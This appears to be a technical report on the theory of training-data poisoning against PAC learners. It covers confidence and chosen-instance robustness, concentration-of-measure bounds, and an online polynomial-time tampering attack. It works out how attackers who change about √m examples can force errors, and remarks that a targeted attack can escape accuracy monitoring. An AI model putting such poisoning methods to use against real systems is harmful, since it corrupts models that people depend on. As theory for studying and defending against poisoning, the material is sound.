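| Risk to be forced (ε) | Confidence without an attack | Average changes for zero confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63% | 1 |
| 0.02 | 87% | 2 |
| 0.05 | 99.4% | 5 |
| 0.10 | 99.997% | 10 |

The attack needs εm changes, a number proportional to the error it causes. If ε shrinks as 2/m while the training set grows, the confidence without an attack stays near 0.87 and two changes are always enough. With a million examples, two changes destroy the learner's confidence at ε = 0.000002, but an error that small would hardly matter to anyone using the hypothesis.

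Confidence robustness thus does not measure lost accuracy. An attack that brings the confidence at 0.99ε down to μ guarantees only that the average risk is at least 0.99ε(1 − μ). An attack can also raise the average risk greatly and leave the confidence high. Suppose a learner normally has a risk of 0.001. One attacker raises the risk to 0.5 in a tenth of all runs and does nothing in the others. The average risk becomes about 5%, but the confidence at 0.02 is still 90%. Another attacker always produces a risk of exactly 0.02, so the average risk is only 2%, but the confidence at 0.02 is zero.

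A low average risk does imply high confidence at a much larger ε. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that a learner with average risk γ has a risk of at most √γ with probability at least 1 − √γ. For example, if the average risk is 1 in 10,000, the risk exceeds 1% in at most 1% of runs.

### Guarantees that bound the risk itself

Another line of research, which grew out of robust statistics, examines how large the risk can become when an attacker controls a given fraction of the data. In *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*, Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who sees the whole honest sample and replaces up to a fraction η of it with arbitrary examples. This attacker is stronger than a plausible polynomial-time attacker because it has unlimited computation and may use false labels. Older work uses almost the same model, called nasty noise,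 in which the number of replaced examples is random and averages η times the sample size.

Empirical risk minimisation, a standard method, gives a bound in this model. The learner outputs the hypothesis in its class that makes the fewest mistakes on the data it receives. The true concept c errs only on replaced examples, so it makes at most ηm mistakes on that data, and the chosen hypothesis makes no more. In the worst case, all of the chosen hypothesis's mistakes fall on honest examples and it also mislabels the honest examples that the attacker removed, of which there are at most ηm, so it makes at most 2ηm mistakes on the original sample. If m is large enough for the complexity of the class, its risk is at most 2η + γ with high probability, where γ is a small margin that shrinks with more data.

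The factor of two is unavoidable for a learner that outputs a fixed hypothesis. Suppose one instance has probability 2η, and two concepts in the class disagree only on its label. The attacker flips the label on half of its appearances, so the data look the same under both concepts. A fixed hypothesis gives this instance one label, which is wrong under one of the concepts and gives a risk of 2η. A hypothesis that labels the instance by a fresh coin toss each time has risk η under either concept. Klivans and colleagues give an algorithm that uses randomised hypotheses to achieve risk η + γ. It runs in polynomial time given a subroutine for empirical risk minimisation and a clean, unlabelled sample from D.

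That subroutine can itself be infeasible. For linear classifiers the problem is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. According to *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (2025), most of the efficient algorithms for this kind of corruption did not reach the best possible error and handled only special classes. Klivans and colleagues also have a method that doesn't need the subroutine for classes that low-degree polynomials approximate well, such as linear classifiers on normally distributed data. This research limits the learner's computation, whereas the 2018 definition limits the attacker's.

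Confidence still needs separate attention in such guarantees. Without an attacker, one can raise it by training several times and testing the hypotheses on further examples. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, explain that this can fail under nasty noise because the attacker sees all the data at once, so the test examples need not be independent of the hypotheses. They give a more careful procedure that turns any learner whose average risk under the attack is at most some value into one whose risk is at most slightly above that value with probability 1 − δ. The amount of data again grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

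A guarantee of this kind implies a lower bound on confidence robustness. Suppose that, against any attacker who changes at most ηm examples, the risk is at most 2η + γ with probability at least 1 − δ. By Markov's inequality, an attacker with average budget b exceeds ηm changes with probability at most b/(ηm). It therefore forces a larger risk with probability at most δ + b/(ηm), and to bring the confidence just above 2η + γ down to μ it needs

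b ≥ (1 − μ − δ) · ηm.

With m = 10,000 examples, η = 0.05 and μ = δ = 0.01, the bound is 490 changes. It grows in proportion to m, which seems to conflict with the theorem that about √m changes can destroy a learner's confidence.

The two results are compatible because they apply at different values of ε. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody note that their attack amplifies a failure that already happens without tampering, with a probability of, say, 1 in 1,000. If a learner has a risk guarantee, the attack has almost no failures to amplify when ε is well above 2η + γ. Failures are common only when ε is close to the learner's usual risk, and forcing one there does little harm. An attacker who changes √m examples controls a fraction 1/√m of the data, so the guarantee limits the risk to 2/√m + γ, which tends to zero as the training set grows.

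The threshold learner is an example, as long as all labels are correct. With 10,000 examples, its risk is at least 0.0002 in about 13% of runs without an attack, and an attacker can guarantee this with two changes on average. The risk reaches 0.02 without an attack with probability about 10^(−88), and an attacker needs 200 changes to force it. An attacker limited to √m = 100 changes can raise the risk to about 1%.

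Other learners are fragile at a large ε. For example, a learner might usually output an excellent hypothesis, but output one that labels every instance negative whenever the number of training examples with a certain feature is divisible by ten. If half of all instances are positive, its risk is 1/2 in about a tenth of runs. An offline attacker can always make the count a multiple of ten with at most five changes, and needs 2.5 on average, regardless of the size of the training set. No guarantee of the kind above can hold for this learner, because it fails in about a tenth of runs even without an attacker.

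## Chosen-instance robustness: forcing an error on one test point

Chosen-instance robustness measures how many training examples an attacker has to change to force an error on one chosen test point. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loan applicant who changes a bank's training data so that the bank's model approves the loan. The applicant gains nothing from errors on other applicants, and may even prefer the model to stay accurate so that the bank keeps using it. An attacker on confidence, by contrast, wants a hypothesis with many errors and does not care where they fall.

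### The definition

Fix a test instance x. The chosen-instance error of a learner L on x, under a tampering algorithm A, is

Err_A(m, c, x) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)], where h = L(A(u)).

The probability is again over the honest training set u and any random choices by A and L, with the test instance x fixed. If A changes nothing, the formula gives the ordinary chosen-instance error, Err(m, c, x), which is the initial failure probability.

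Mahloujifar and Mahmoody define the robustness for numbers 0 < μ < ρ ≤ 1. The μ-to-ρ computational chosen-instance robustness of L for x is at most b if there is a polynomial-time tampering algorithm A, which may depend on x, such that for every concept c in the class with Err(m, c, x) ≥ μ,

- A has average budget at most b, and
- Err_A(m, c, x) ≥ ρ.

The meaning of "at most b", the attacker's three oracles and the version for unlimited computation carry over unchanged from the confidence definition.

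The attacker knows x and the learner does not. The definition allows a completely different attack for each x, but Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's general attack needs only one program that takes x as an input.

This definition needs no slack like the step from ε to 0.99ε, because the attacker can check exactly whether a training set causes the error, without estimating from samples. The attacker trains the learner on the set, applies the resulting hypothesis to x and compares the answer with c(x). The definition also has no error parameter ε, because it concerns only one test instance.

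In this definition the attacker raises the chosen-instance error from μ to ρ, while in the confidence definition it lowers the confidence from ρ to μ. Both attacks aim to make a bad event more likely, since chosen-instance error is the probability of the bad event and confidence is the probability that it does not occur. For example, lowering the confidence from 0.87 to 0.01 raises the probability of a bad hypothesis from 0.13 to 0.99. Replacing μ with 1 − ρ and ρ with 1 − μ turns a statement about chosen-instance error into one about confidence.

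After their main theorem, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody give one set of conditions under which few changes suffice for both measures: μ must not be too small, and ρ may be very close to 1. These conditions are right for chosen-instance error but not for confidence. For confidence, a ρ very close to 1 means that the learner hardly ever fails before any poisoning, and their bound on the number of changes can then exceed m.

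### The threshold learner at x = 0.52

Suppose the threshold learner has 100 examples, the true threshold is 1/2, and the test instance is x = 0.52, whose correct label is positive. The learner mislabels x exactly when no training example lies between 0.5 and 0.52, which is also when its risk is at least 0.02. These two events differ only if an example equals 0.52, which practically never happens. The chosen-instance error without an attack is therefore 0.13, the same as the initial failure probability for confidence at ε = 0.02.

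As in the attack on confidence, the attacker replaces every positive example up to 0.52 with the number 1, which takes two changes on average and makes the error certain. This time the attacker doesn't have to search for the true threshold, because the labels in the training set show which examples are positive.

The same attack works for every other concept that meets the starting condition with μ = 0.98^100. If the true threshold t is at most 0.52, the learner errs on 0.52 when no example falls between t and 0.52. This has probability at least μ only if t is at least 0.5, and the attacker then replaces at most two examples on average. If t is above 0.52, the correct label is negative and the learner always predicts it, so the definition doesn't apply to the concept. As with confidence, no attacker can make the error certain with fewer changes, so the robustness from 0.13 to 1 is exactly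 2.

It is also 2 for almost every other x, since the class always contains a concept whose threshold lies 0.02 below x. For one fixed concept, however, robustness varies greatly between test instances. With the true threshold at 1/2, the learner mislabels 0.501 in 90% of runs without any attack, and making the error certain takes 0.1 changes on average. It mislabels 0.6 in only about 0.003% of runs without an attack, and the attacker needs ten changes. The instance 0.4 is safe because correctly labelled data cannot push the learner's threshold below 1/2.

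Risk and chosen-instance error are closely linked here because the learner's errors always form an interval that starts at 1/2. A hypothesis that mislabels 0.52 also mislabels everything between 1/2 and 0.52, so its risk is at least 0.02.

### Two learners that separate the measures

Other learners can be fragile by one measure but not the other. The following two examples are made up for this report, and are artificial to keep the arithmetic simple.

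The memorising learner receives 10,000 examples. One rare instance r has probability 1 in 5,000, and the learner labels all other instances correctly whatever the training data. If r occurs in the training data, the learner memorises its label. Otherwise it labels r negative, although the correct label is positive. About 14% of honest training sets don't contain r, so the chosen-instance error on r is about 14% without an attack. An attacker can make the error certain by replacing each appearance of r with another correctly labelled instance, which takes two changes on average.

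After this attack, the hypothesis still labels 99.98% of instances correctly. No attacker can raise its risk further, even by changing all 10,000 examples, because r is the only instance that the learner can get wrong. The confidence at ε = 0.001 is therefore 1 with or without an attack. The attack would lower the confidence only at an ε of 0.0002 or less.

Memorisation may make real models vulnerable too. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, attacked several kinds of model and observed that the more accurate ones, such as convolutional neural networks, could be easier to mislead on a particular test instance. They suggest, as a possible interpretation, that models which fit their training data closely are easier to confuse at one point.

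The moving-arc learner shows the opposite case. Its instances are drawn uniformly from a circle of circumference 1, and the correct label is negative everywhere. The learner labels an arc of length 0.02 positive, running clockwise from the first training example, and labels the rest negative. The risk is exactly 0.02 for every training set, so the confidence at 0.02 is zero even without an attack. But the learner mislabels a given point x only if the first example falls within 0.02 counterclockwise of x, so the chosen-instance error is 2% at every point.

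An attacker can make an error on x certain by placing the first example just before x. This takes at most one change, and 0.98 changes on average. The risk is still exactly 0.02, so someone who monitors only the overall accuracy will not notice the attack.

Now suppose the learner picks the position of the arc at random and ignores the training data. The confidence at 0.02 is still zero and the error at each point is still 2%, but no change to the data can raise the risk or the error at x. So an attacker can't always force an error on a chosen point, even when the learner is very likely to produce a bad hypothesis. The general theorem on chosen-instance robustness excludes this case by requiring a deterministic learner.

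### What averages over test points reveal

Although the two measures can come apart, the underlying errors have the same average. Draw a training set u and, independently, a test instance x. The probability that the learner mislabels x is the same whether one averages over x first or over u first:

E_x[Err(m, c, x)] = E_u[risk(h)].

Mahloujifar and colleagues, in their work on p-tampering, call this number the average error and relate it to PAC learning. If a learner does not meet the PAC criterion for some ε and δ, its risk exceeds ε with probability greater than δ. The runs with risk above ε are then enough to make the average error greater than εδ. If the learner meets the criterion, runs with risk at most ε contribute at most ε to the average. The remaining runs contribute at most δ, since risk can't exceed 1, so the average error is at most ε + δ.

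The first step also explains the square roots in the earlier relation between average risk and confidence. If a learner with average error γ failed the PAC criterion for ε = δ = √γ, its average error would exceed √γ · √γ = γ, a contradiction, so it is a (√γ, √γ)-PAC learner. For the threshold learner with 100 examples, γ is about 0.01, so the relation guarantees a risk of at most 0.1 in at least 90% of runs, though the true figure is 99.997%. The guarantee can't be much better in general, because a learner with a risk of 0.1 in a tenth of all runs and no errors in the others also has an average error of 0.01.

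A small average error also limits how many test instances satisfy the starting condition of the chosen-instance definition. By Markov's inequality, if the average error is γ, the instances with an error of at least μ have a total probability of at most γ/μ. If the average error is 0.001, the instances that the learner mislabels in at least 10% of its runs have a total probability of at most 1%. An attack that starts from μ = 0.1 therefore applies to few test instances of an accurate learner. The attacker's target may still be one of them, because a rare instance like r can have an error of at least 0.1 however small the average error is.

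These relations also hold for poisoned data if the attacker uses one poisoned training set for all test instances. They fail if the attacker can see x before choosing the training set. Against the moving-arc learner, the attacker can raise the error to 100% at every x by preparing a different training set for each x, even though no hypothesis that this learner outputs has a risk above 2%.

### What the attacker knows about the test instance

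Papers on poisoning use "error" for three different quantities. They are easiest to compare for an attacker with unlimited computing power who sees the honest training set u and may change at most b examples. Let v be any training set the attacker can produce this way, and let h_v be the hypothesis that the learner outputs on v.

- The chosen-instance error at a fixed x is the probability, over u, that h_v(x) ≠ c(x) for some v.
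- The average targeted error is the same probability when x is also random and the attacker sees x before choosing v.
- The poisoned risk is the average, over u, of the largest risk that any h_v has. Here the attacker has to choose one v for all test instances.

The average targeted error is the average of the chosen-instance error over all x. It can't be smaller than the poisoned risk, because an attacker who sees x is free to ignore it. For an attacker who uses only correct labels and changes at most two examples, the three learners have these errors:

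| | Threshold learner, 100 examples | Memorising learner | Moving-arc learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen-instance error | 68% at x = 0.52 | 68% at r | 100% at every x |
| Average targeted error | 3% | 0.014% | 100% |
| Poisoned risk | 3% | 0.014% | 2% |

Against the threshold learner, the attacker gains nothing from seeing x before it acts, because its best move is to remove the two smallest positive examples whatever x is. Seeing x doesn't help against the memorising learner either, since only r is worth attacking. Against the moving-arc learner, however, the best place for the first example depends entirely on x.

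Work on how far an attacker can amplify an existing weakness uses the chosen-instance error at a fixed x. Examples include the p-tampering papers and the 2018 results for both limited and unlimited attackers. Hanneke and colleagues point out that such results show how to raise the error on a specific test instance, say from 0.01 to 0.5, but not what fraction of the test population is vulnerable.

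Research on learners that resist targeted attacks mostly uses the average targeted error. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, describe it as a game. The game starts with a training sample and a labelled test example drawn independently from the same distribution. The attacker sees both and changes up to a fixed fraction of the sample. The learner then trains on the changed sample and predicts the label of the test instance. Ordinary PAC theory assumes that the training data and the test instance are independent, but here they are not, because the attacker adapts the data to the test example. The attacker may also insert false labels, which the chosen-instance definition of 2018 forbids.

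Gao and colleagues also define robustness for a single training set as the smallest number of changes that makes the learner mislabel x, or zero if the learner already does. The average of this number over honest training sets is the average number of changes an unlimited offline attacker needs to make the error certain. Apart from the rule about correct labels, this average therefore matches the chosen-instance robustness for ρ = 1 and a single concept.

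Older work on malicious and nasty noise, including the bounds of Kearns and Li, concerns the poisoned risk, because the adversary does not know the test instance. Confidence robustness also concerns this risk, since it measures how often a single poisoned training set leads to a risk of at least ε. In what Hanneke and colleagues call subpopulation attacks, the attacker knows the group from which the test instance will come, such as loan applicants from one town, but not the instance itself.

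A result about one of these quantities may imply little about another. A learner with an average targeted error of at most 1% may still mislabel a particular instance every time, if that instance has a probability of 1% or less. Some learners keep the average targeted error small against limited budgets, and attacks that make an error certain on one such instance don't contradict their guarantees.

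### One function for both bad events

Despite their differences, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody can treat confidence and chosen-instance error with a single theorem. They describe each bad event by a function of the m training instances that takes only the values 0 and 1:

- f₁(x₁, …, x_m) = 1 if the learner, trained on these instances with their correct labels, mislabels x, and 0 otherwise.
- f₂(x₁, …, x_m) = 1 if the learner, trained in the same way, outputs a hypothesis of risk at least ε, and 0 otherwise.

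On honest data, the average of f₁ is Err(m, c, x) and the average of f₂ is 1 − Conf(m, c, ε). A method that changes a few of the m inputs to make either function equal 1 more often is therefore a poisoning attack. The attack satisfies the rule about correct labels because the functions take only instances as inputs and the concept c supplies the labels.

Earlier work also used one argument to get two results. In their work on p-tampering, Mahloujifar and colleagues derived an attack on a chosen test example and an attack on PAC learners from one theorem about raising the average of a function. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar and colleagues proved their result for confidence, then obtained the one for chosen-instance error by changing only the set of bad training sets in the proof.

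The reduction extends to any property of the hypothesis that the attacker can check efficiently. The loan applicant might want the loan approved while the model's overall risk stays below 1%, so that the bank has no reason to retrain the model. The corresponding function equals 1 only if both conditions hold, with a little slack for estimating the risk. Both conditions holding can't be more likely than approval alone, so the attacker may have to start from a lower probability, which raises the general bound on the number of changes.

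Mahloujifar and Mahmoody also apply their theorem to evasion attacks. There, the inputs are the independent parts of a single test instance, such as its separate features, and the function equals 1 if an already trained hypothesis mislabels the instance.

The learner has to be deterministic, because otherwise the training data alone doesn't determine whether the bad event occurs. One way around this is to define the bad event through the probabilities of the learner's possible outputs, for example as "given this training set, the learner mislabels x with probability at least 1/2". This is either true or false for each training set, as Mahloujifar and colleagues remark in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*.

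The p-tampering work instead lets the function f take any value between 0 and 1, namely the probability that the learner mislabels x given the training data. If f has mean μ and variance ν on honest data, the attacker can raise its mean by approximately

p · ν / (1 − p(1 − μ)).

If f takes only the values 0 and 1, its variance is μ(1 − μ), which gives the earlier formula for deterministic learners. For the learner that places its arc at random, f is 0.02 on every training set, so its variance is zero and the formula correctly gives no gain.

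## How few changes an attacker with unlimited computation needs

If a bad event is a function of the training instances, an attack can be measured by a distance, the number of instances that must change for the function to go from 0 to 1. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar and colleagues bounded this distance for an offline attacker with unlimited computation. The bound holds for every deterministic learner, concept and distribution, and depends only on the number of examples m and the initial failure probability δ.

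- With a worst-case budget of √(m · ln(1/(δγ))) changes, the attacker can reduce the probability that the learner escapes the bad event to γ.
- With an average budget of √(m · ln(1/δ)/2) changes, the attacker can make the bad event certain.

The attacker inserts only correctly labeled examples. For m = 10,000, δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the worst-case budget is about 263 changes, or 2.6% of the data, and the average budget is about 107. By comparison, the general guarantee for p-tampering, where the changeable examples are chosen at random, gives a 99% success probability only if 99.6% of the examples are changeable.

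### Concentration of measure

Each possible training set can be treated as a point in a space with m coordinates, one for each example. The distance between two points is their Hamming distance, the number of coordinates in which they differ. In the simple case where each example is a single fair bit and m = 10,000, two random points differ in about 5,000 coordinates.

The set of all points with at most 5,000 ones contains about half of the space. A point with 5,100 ones is 100 changes away from this set. The number of ones has a standard deviation of 50, so about 99.9% of all points have at most 5,150 ones and lie within 150 changes of the set. Nearly all points in 10,000 dimensions are therefore close to the boundary between the two halves, whereas in a square or a cube many points are far from a given half.

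The same is true of every other set that contains half of the points. For fair bits, this follows from Harper's 1966 theorem that, among all sets of a given probability, those defined by a limit on the number of ones are the hardest to reach. The general phenomenon, called concentration of measure, occurs whenever the coordinates are independent, whatever their distributions, so it applies to training examples drawn independently from any D.

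A bad event usually has a probability well below one half, but concentration still helps the attacker. Let F be the set of bad training sets, with probability 0.1, and let D be the set of training sets more than b changes away from F. Suppose D had probability at least one half. If b is a large enough multiple of √m, more than 90% of all training sets lie within b changes of any set that large, so at least one member of F would lie within b changes of D. This contradicts the definition of D. Over half of all training sets therefore lie within b changes of F, and order √m more changes are enough to reach F from nearly all of them.

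Talagrand (1994), in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*, proved a precise version in one step. Let d(u, F) be the smallest number of changes that turn the training set u into a member of F. Then

Pr[d(u, F) ≥ b] ≤ (1/δ) · e^(−b²/m).

The proof bounds the average of e^(t·d(u, F)) for a number t > 0. Talagrand shows that this average is at most a^m/δ, where a = (2 + e^t + e^(−t))/4, by induction on the number of examples. Suppose the last example is w. There are two ways to reach F:

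- Keep w and change the earlier examples until they form a bad training set together with w. Let F(w) be the set of earlier examples for which this holds.
- Change w too, which costs one more change. The earlier examples then only have to reach the union B of all the sets F(w).

By the induction hypothesis, the average over the earlier examples is at most a^(m−1) times the smaller of 1/Pr[F(w)] and e^t/Pr[B]. Let g(w) = Pr[F(w)]/Pr[B], which lies between 0 and 1. Averaging over w then gives the claim for m examples, provided that

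E[min(1/g, e^t)] · E[g] ≤ a.

The left side is largest when g is 1 with probability one half and e^(−t) otherwise, and it then equals (1 + e^t)/2 · (1 + e^(−t))/2 = a. The single-example case follows from the same inequality, with g equal to 1 on F and 0 elsewhere.

Since a ≤ e^(t²/4), Markov's inequality bounds the probability of a distance of at least b by e^(−tb + mt²/4)/δ. Choosing t = 2b/m gives the stated result.

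### The worst-case budget

Let F_b be the expansion of F by b, the set of all training sets that at most b changes can turn into a bad one. The attacker reads the honest training set u. If u is in F_b, the attacker replaces it with a member of F at most b changes away. Otherwise, the attacker leaves u unchanged.

The attacker never exceeds its budget of b. It also never uses a false label, since the concept c supplies the labels.

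If u lies in F_b, the learner trains on a member of F and the bad event occurs. If u lies outside F_b, it also lies outside F, so the bad event does not occur. The learner therefore escapes exactly when u is outside F_b, and by Talagrand's inequality the probability of this is at most e^(−b²/m)/δ. Setting this equal to γ and solving for b gives

b = √(m · ln(1/(δγ))).

The printed proof of Theorem 4.5, the version for confidence, mixes up success and failure in two places. It equates the remaining confidence with the probability that u lies in F_b, and so concludes that this confidence is at least 1 − γ, the reverse of what the theorem claims. It also gives the probability of F as the initial confidence, although F contains the training sets on which the learner fails. The argument is sound once both slips are corrected.

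### The average budget

For the average budget, the attacker always moves to the nearest member of F, however far away it is. The bad event is then certain, and the average cost is the mean of d(u, F). To bound this mean, Mahloujifar and colleagues use McDiarmid's inequality. It applies to any function f of m independent inputs that changes by at most 1 when one input changes. If f has mean a, then for every s ≥ 0

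Pr[f ≤ a − s] ≤ e^(−2s²/m),

and the same bound holds for f ≥ a + s. One can see the reason by revealing the inputs one at a time and updating the expected value of f after each. Every update is small and the updates average zero, so they partly cancel, like gains and losses in a fair game. Their total is rarely much larger than √m.

The distance to F meets the condition, because changing one example changes the distance by at most 1. It is zero exactly when u belongs to F, which has probability δ. Setting s = a therefore gives

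δ = Pr[d(u, F) = 0] ≤ e^(−2a²/m),

and hence

a ≤ √(m · ln(1/δ)/2).

If the average distance were much larger than √m, honest data would almost never have distance zero, because that would be an extreme deviation from the mean. But a distance of zero occurs with probability δ, so the average can't be that large. The bound grows slowly as failures become rarer. For m = 10,000, reducing δ from one in ten to one in a million raises the bound from 107 to 263.

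The upper tail of McDiarmid's inequality also improves the worst-case budget. The mean distance is at most √(m · ln(1/δ)/2), and the distance exceeds its mean by √(m · ln(1/γ)/2) or more with probability at most γ, so a budget equal to the sum of these two terms is enough. In the example, this budget is 259 instead of 263, and it is never larger than the budget from Talagrand's simpler inequality. Talagrand also derived this bound by his own method and noted that it matched the best bound known from McDiarmid's approach.

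Information theorists call such results the blowing-up lemma and use them to prove limits on reliable communication. According to *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding (Second Edition)* (2012), the original proof was rather technical and relied on a delicate inequality due to Margulis. *Random noise increases Kolmogorov complexity and Hausdorff dimension* (2018) applies the short derivation from McDiarmid's inequality to the complexity of noisy bit strings, and *A strong converse for stabilizer codes over Pauli channels* (2026) applies it to quantum error correction.

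### The same bounds for one test point

Theorem 4.8 covers chosen-instance error, for which F contains the training sets that make the learner mislabel the chosen test point x. The worst-case budget is the same as before. The printed theorem gives an average budget of √(m · ln(1/δ)), which is true but unnecessarily weak, because the distance argument applies unchanged and gives √(m · ln(1/δ)/2). In the example, this lowers the bound from 152 changes to 107.

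These results bound both robustness measures for attackers with unlimited computation. The attacker always switches to the nearest bad training set, and this rule is the same for every concept, as the definitions require. For a deterministic learner, the ρ-to-μ confidence robustness is therefore at most √(m · ln(1/(1 − ρ))/2) for every μ, and the μ-to-ρ chosen-instance robustness is at most √(m · ln(1/μ)/2), even for ρ = 1. The target probability doesn't appear in either bound because the attack always succeeds.

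### A learner that needs √m changes

A made-up example shows that no general bound can grow more slowly than √m. Suppose each of 10,000 training examples has a feature bit set by a fair coin toss. The learner counts the ones and mislabels a certain test point exactly when there are at least 5,064. The count has mean 5,000 and standard deviation 50, so the learner mislabels the point for about 10% of honest training sets.

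To cause the error, an attacker replaces examples that have the bit 0 with correctly labelled examples that have the bit 1. Each replacement raises the count by one, and no single change can raise it by more. The number of changes needed is therefore the honest count's shortfall from 5,064, which averages about 66. Even an attacker with unlimited computation cannot make the error certain with fewer. An attacker that accepts a 99% chance of success needs only about two fewer changes on average, and must still be allowed up to 180 in the worst case.

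The average shortfall grows as about 0.66 · √m, so the general bound has the right order of growth and is about 1.6 times the average number of changes needed against this learner. By Harper's theorem, no other bad event of the same probability is harder to reach when the examples are fair bits. Talagrand suggested that fair bits are intuitively the worst case among product distributions, at least for sets of probability one half or more. If this holds for smaller sets too, 107 is a considerable overestimate for every learner.

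The threshold learner is much easier to attack. With 10,000 examples and no attack, its risk is at least 0.00023 in about 10% of runs. An attacker can make this certain by changing every example in the interval just above the true threshold, which takes 2.3 changes on average. If a bad event of this kind has probability δ without an attack, making it certain takes about ln(1/δ) changes on average, whatever the size of the training set.

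The following table compares approximately how many changes the attacker needs when δ = 0.1. For each m, the risk that the attacker must force on the threshold learner is set so that δ stays at 0.1.

| | Average changes for certain success, m = 10,000 | Worst-case budget for 99% success, m = 10,000 | Average changes for certain success, m = 1,000,000 | Worst-case budget for 99% success, m = 1,000,000 |
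|---|---|---|---|---|
| General upper bound | 107 | 263 | 1,073 | 2,628 |
| Counting learner | 66 | 180 | 664 | 1,800 |
| Threshold learner | 2.3 | 6 | 2.3 | 6 |

The counting learner gives every example the same small influence, so the attacker has to overcome a random fluctuation of order √m. The threshold learner's output depends only on its smallest positive example, so a few changes near the true threshold are enough to move it. The theorem therefore limits how robust a deterministic learner can be, but doesn't guarantee any robustness.

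### Why the proof gives no efficient attack

Concentration of measure guarantees that a bad training set usually exists close to the honest one, but the proof doesn't give a fast way to find it, so Mahloujifar and Mahmoody classify this as an exponential-time attack.

Random changes do not help the attacker. Suppose the counting learner's honest training set contains exactly 5,000 ones, so a bad training set is 64 changes away. If the attacker flips the bits of 107 randomly chosen examples, about half of the flips raise the count and the rest lower it. To reach 5,064, at least 86 flips must raise it, which happens less than once in ten billion attempts. With a million examples and 1,073 flips, the probability is about 10^(−90).

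An attacker who knows the counting rule would turn 64 zeros into ones, but the rule can be hidden from an attacker who can only query the learner. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, used such a hidden rule to prove that simple search methods fail. In poisoning terms, each position in the training sequence has a secret random bit, and the bad event occurs if at least half of the examples match the bits for their positions. Without an attack, this happens with probability about one half. When it doesn't happen, the number of matches is typically short of half by order √m.

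Suppose the attacker draws up a list of candidate training sets in advance, each differing from the honest one in at most m^0.9 positions. The attacker doesn't know the preferred bits, so its changes create about as many matches as they destroy. Changing k examples typically shifts the total by only about √k, which is at most m^0.45 and too small to make up a shortfall of order √m. The probability that a given candidate succeeds is smaller than any inverse polynomial in m, so a list of polynomial length succeeds barely more often than making no changes.

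Choosing each candidate based on earlier results does not help either, as long as the attacker tries only training sets within its budget. The attacker can stop at the first success, so every earlier trial fails. These failures tell it nothing that would change its next choice, so it could have written the whole list beforehand. Etesami and colleagues conclude that an efficient attack that works for every bad event must also query training sets far outside its budget, even though it never submits them.

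## A polynomial-time attack that works online

An attacker with limited computing power can still find damaging changes. In 2018 Mahloujifar and Mahmoody gave a polynomial-time attack that changes on the order of √m examples, unless the bad event is rare. The attack is online. Before choosing each example, the attacker trains the learner on many simulated completions of the data to estimate how likely the bad event has become. Most of these completions differ from the honest training set in far more positions than the attacker may change, so the argument Etesami and colleagues used to rule out simple searches near the honest data does not apply.

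### What Theorem 3.1 guarantees

The attack rests on a general result about functions f of m independent inputs that take only the values 0 and 1. For poisoning, the inputs are the training examples, and f equals 1 when the bad event occurs. Let μ be the probability that f = 1 on honest inputs, and let ρ be any target between μ and 1. Theorem 3.1 of Mahloujifar and Mahmoody states that some online tampering algorithm has these properties:

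- It makes f equal to 1 with probability at least ρ.
- Its average budget is at most (2/μ) · √(m · ln(2/(1 − ρ))).
- Given oracle access to f and a sampler for the inputs, it runs in time polynomial in m, ℓ, 1/μ and 1/(1 − ρ), where ℓ is the largest number of bits in one input.

The target ρ must stay below 1. As it approaches 1, the budget and the running time grow without limit, because an attacker who works from samples always has some chance of drawing a wrong conclusion from them.

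### The running estimate and the attack rule

After the attacker has fixed the examples v₁, …, v_i, the running estimate a(v₁, …, v_i) is the probability that the bad event occurs if all the remaining examples are honest. The estimate starts at μ and ends at 1 if the bad event occurs and at 0 if not, so the attacker tries to move it from μ to 1.

The gain of a candidate for position i is the amount by which it would change the running estimate:

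g(v₁, …, v_i) = a(v₁, …, v_i) − a(v₁, …, v_{i−1}).

An honest random example has an average gain of zero, because the estimate before position i already averages over every example that could appear there, so the best candidate for any position has a gain of at least zero.

The attacker picks a small threshold τ. At position i, let w be the candidate with the largest gain.

- If the gain of w is at least τ, the attacker puts w in position i, whatever the honest example is.
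- If the gain of w is below τ but the honest example would lower the estimate by τ or more, the attacker also puts w in position i.
- In all other cases the attacker keeps the honest example.

(The informal version in the paper's introduction leaves τ out of the second condition, so the attacker replaces every example that lowers the estimate at all. Against a learner that counts bits, that could mean changing half the data. The proof uses the rule given here.)

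The threshold learner with 100 examples and a true threshold of 1/2 illustrates the rule. The bad event, a risk of at least 0.02, occurs when no example falls between 0.5 and 0.52. As long as none has, the running estimate of the bad event's probability is 0.98^k, where k is the number of examples still to come. The estimate starts at 0.133. Let τ be 0.05. If the first example is 0.31, the estimate rises to 0.135. No example can ever raise the estimate by more than 0.02, which is below τ, so the attacker keeps this one. If the second example is 0.51, keeping it would drop the estimate from 0.135 to zero, so the attacker replaces it, say with 0.9, and the estimate rises to 0.138. The attacker therefore changes exactly the examples that fall between 0.5 and 0.52, two on average, and the bad event is certain. This is the same attack as the earlier one, but the general rule finds it without knowledge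 of how this learner works.

It also shows why the attacker must look at the honest example before deciding whether to replace it. Even the best candidate would help the attacker almost not at all, but an unlucky honest example would ruin the attack.

### Why the idealised attack succeeds

We assume for now that the attacker can compute the running estimate exactly. The proof separates the estimate's changes at positions where the attacker intervenes from those at positions where it keeps the honest example.

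An intervention never lowers the estimate, since w has a gain of at least zero. Only kept examples can do damage. Let t_i be the gain at position i if the attacker keeps the honest example, and 0 if it intervenes. These steps have two useful properties:

- Each t_i lies strictly between −τ and τ, because the attacker intervenes whenever a larger gain is available or a larger loss has arrived.
- Whatever happened before, the average of t_i is at least zero. If the best candidate gains τ or more, t_i is simply 0. Otherwise t_i is the gain of a random honest example, which averages zero, except that the rule has turned all losses of τ or more into 0, and this can only raise the average.

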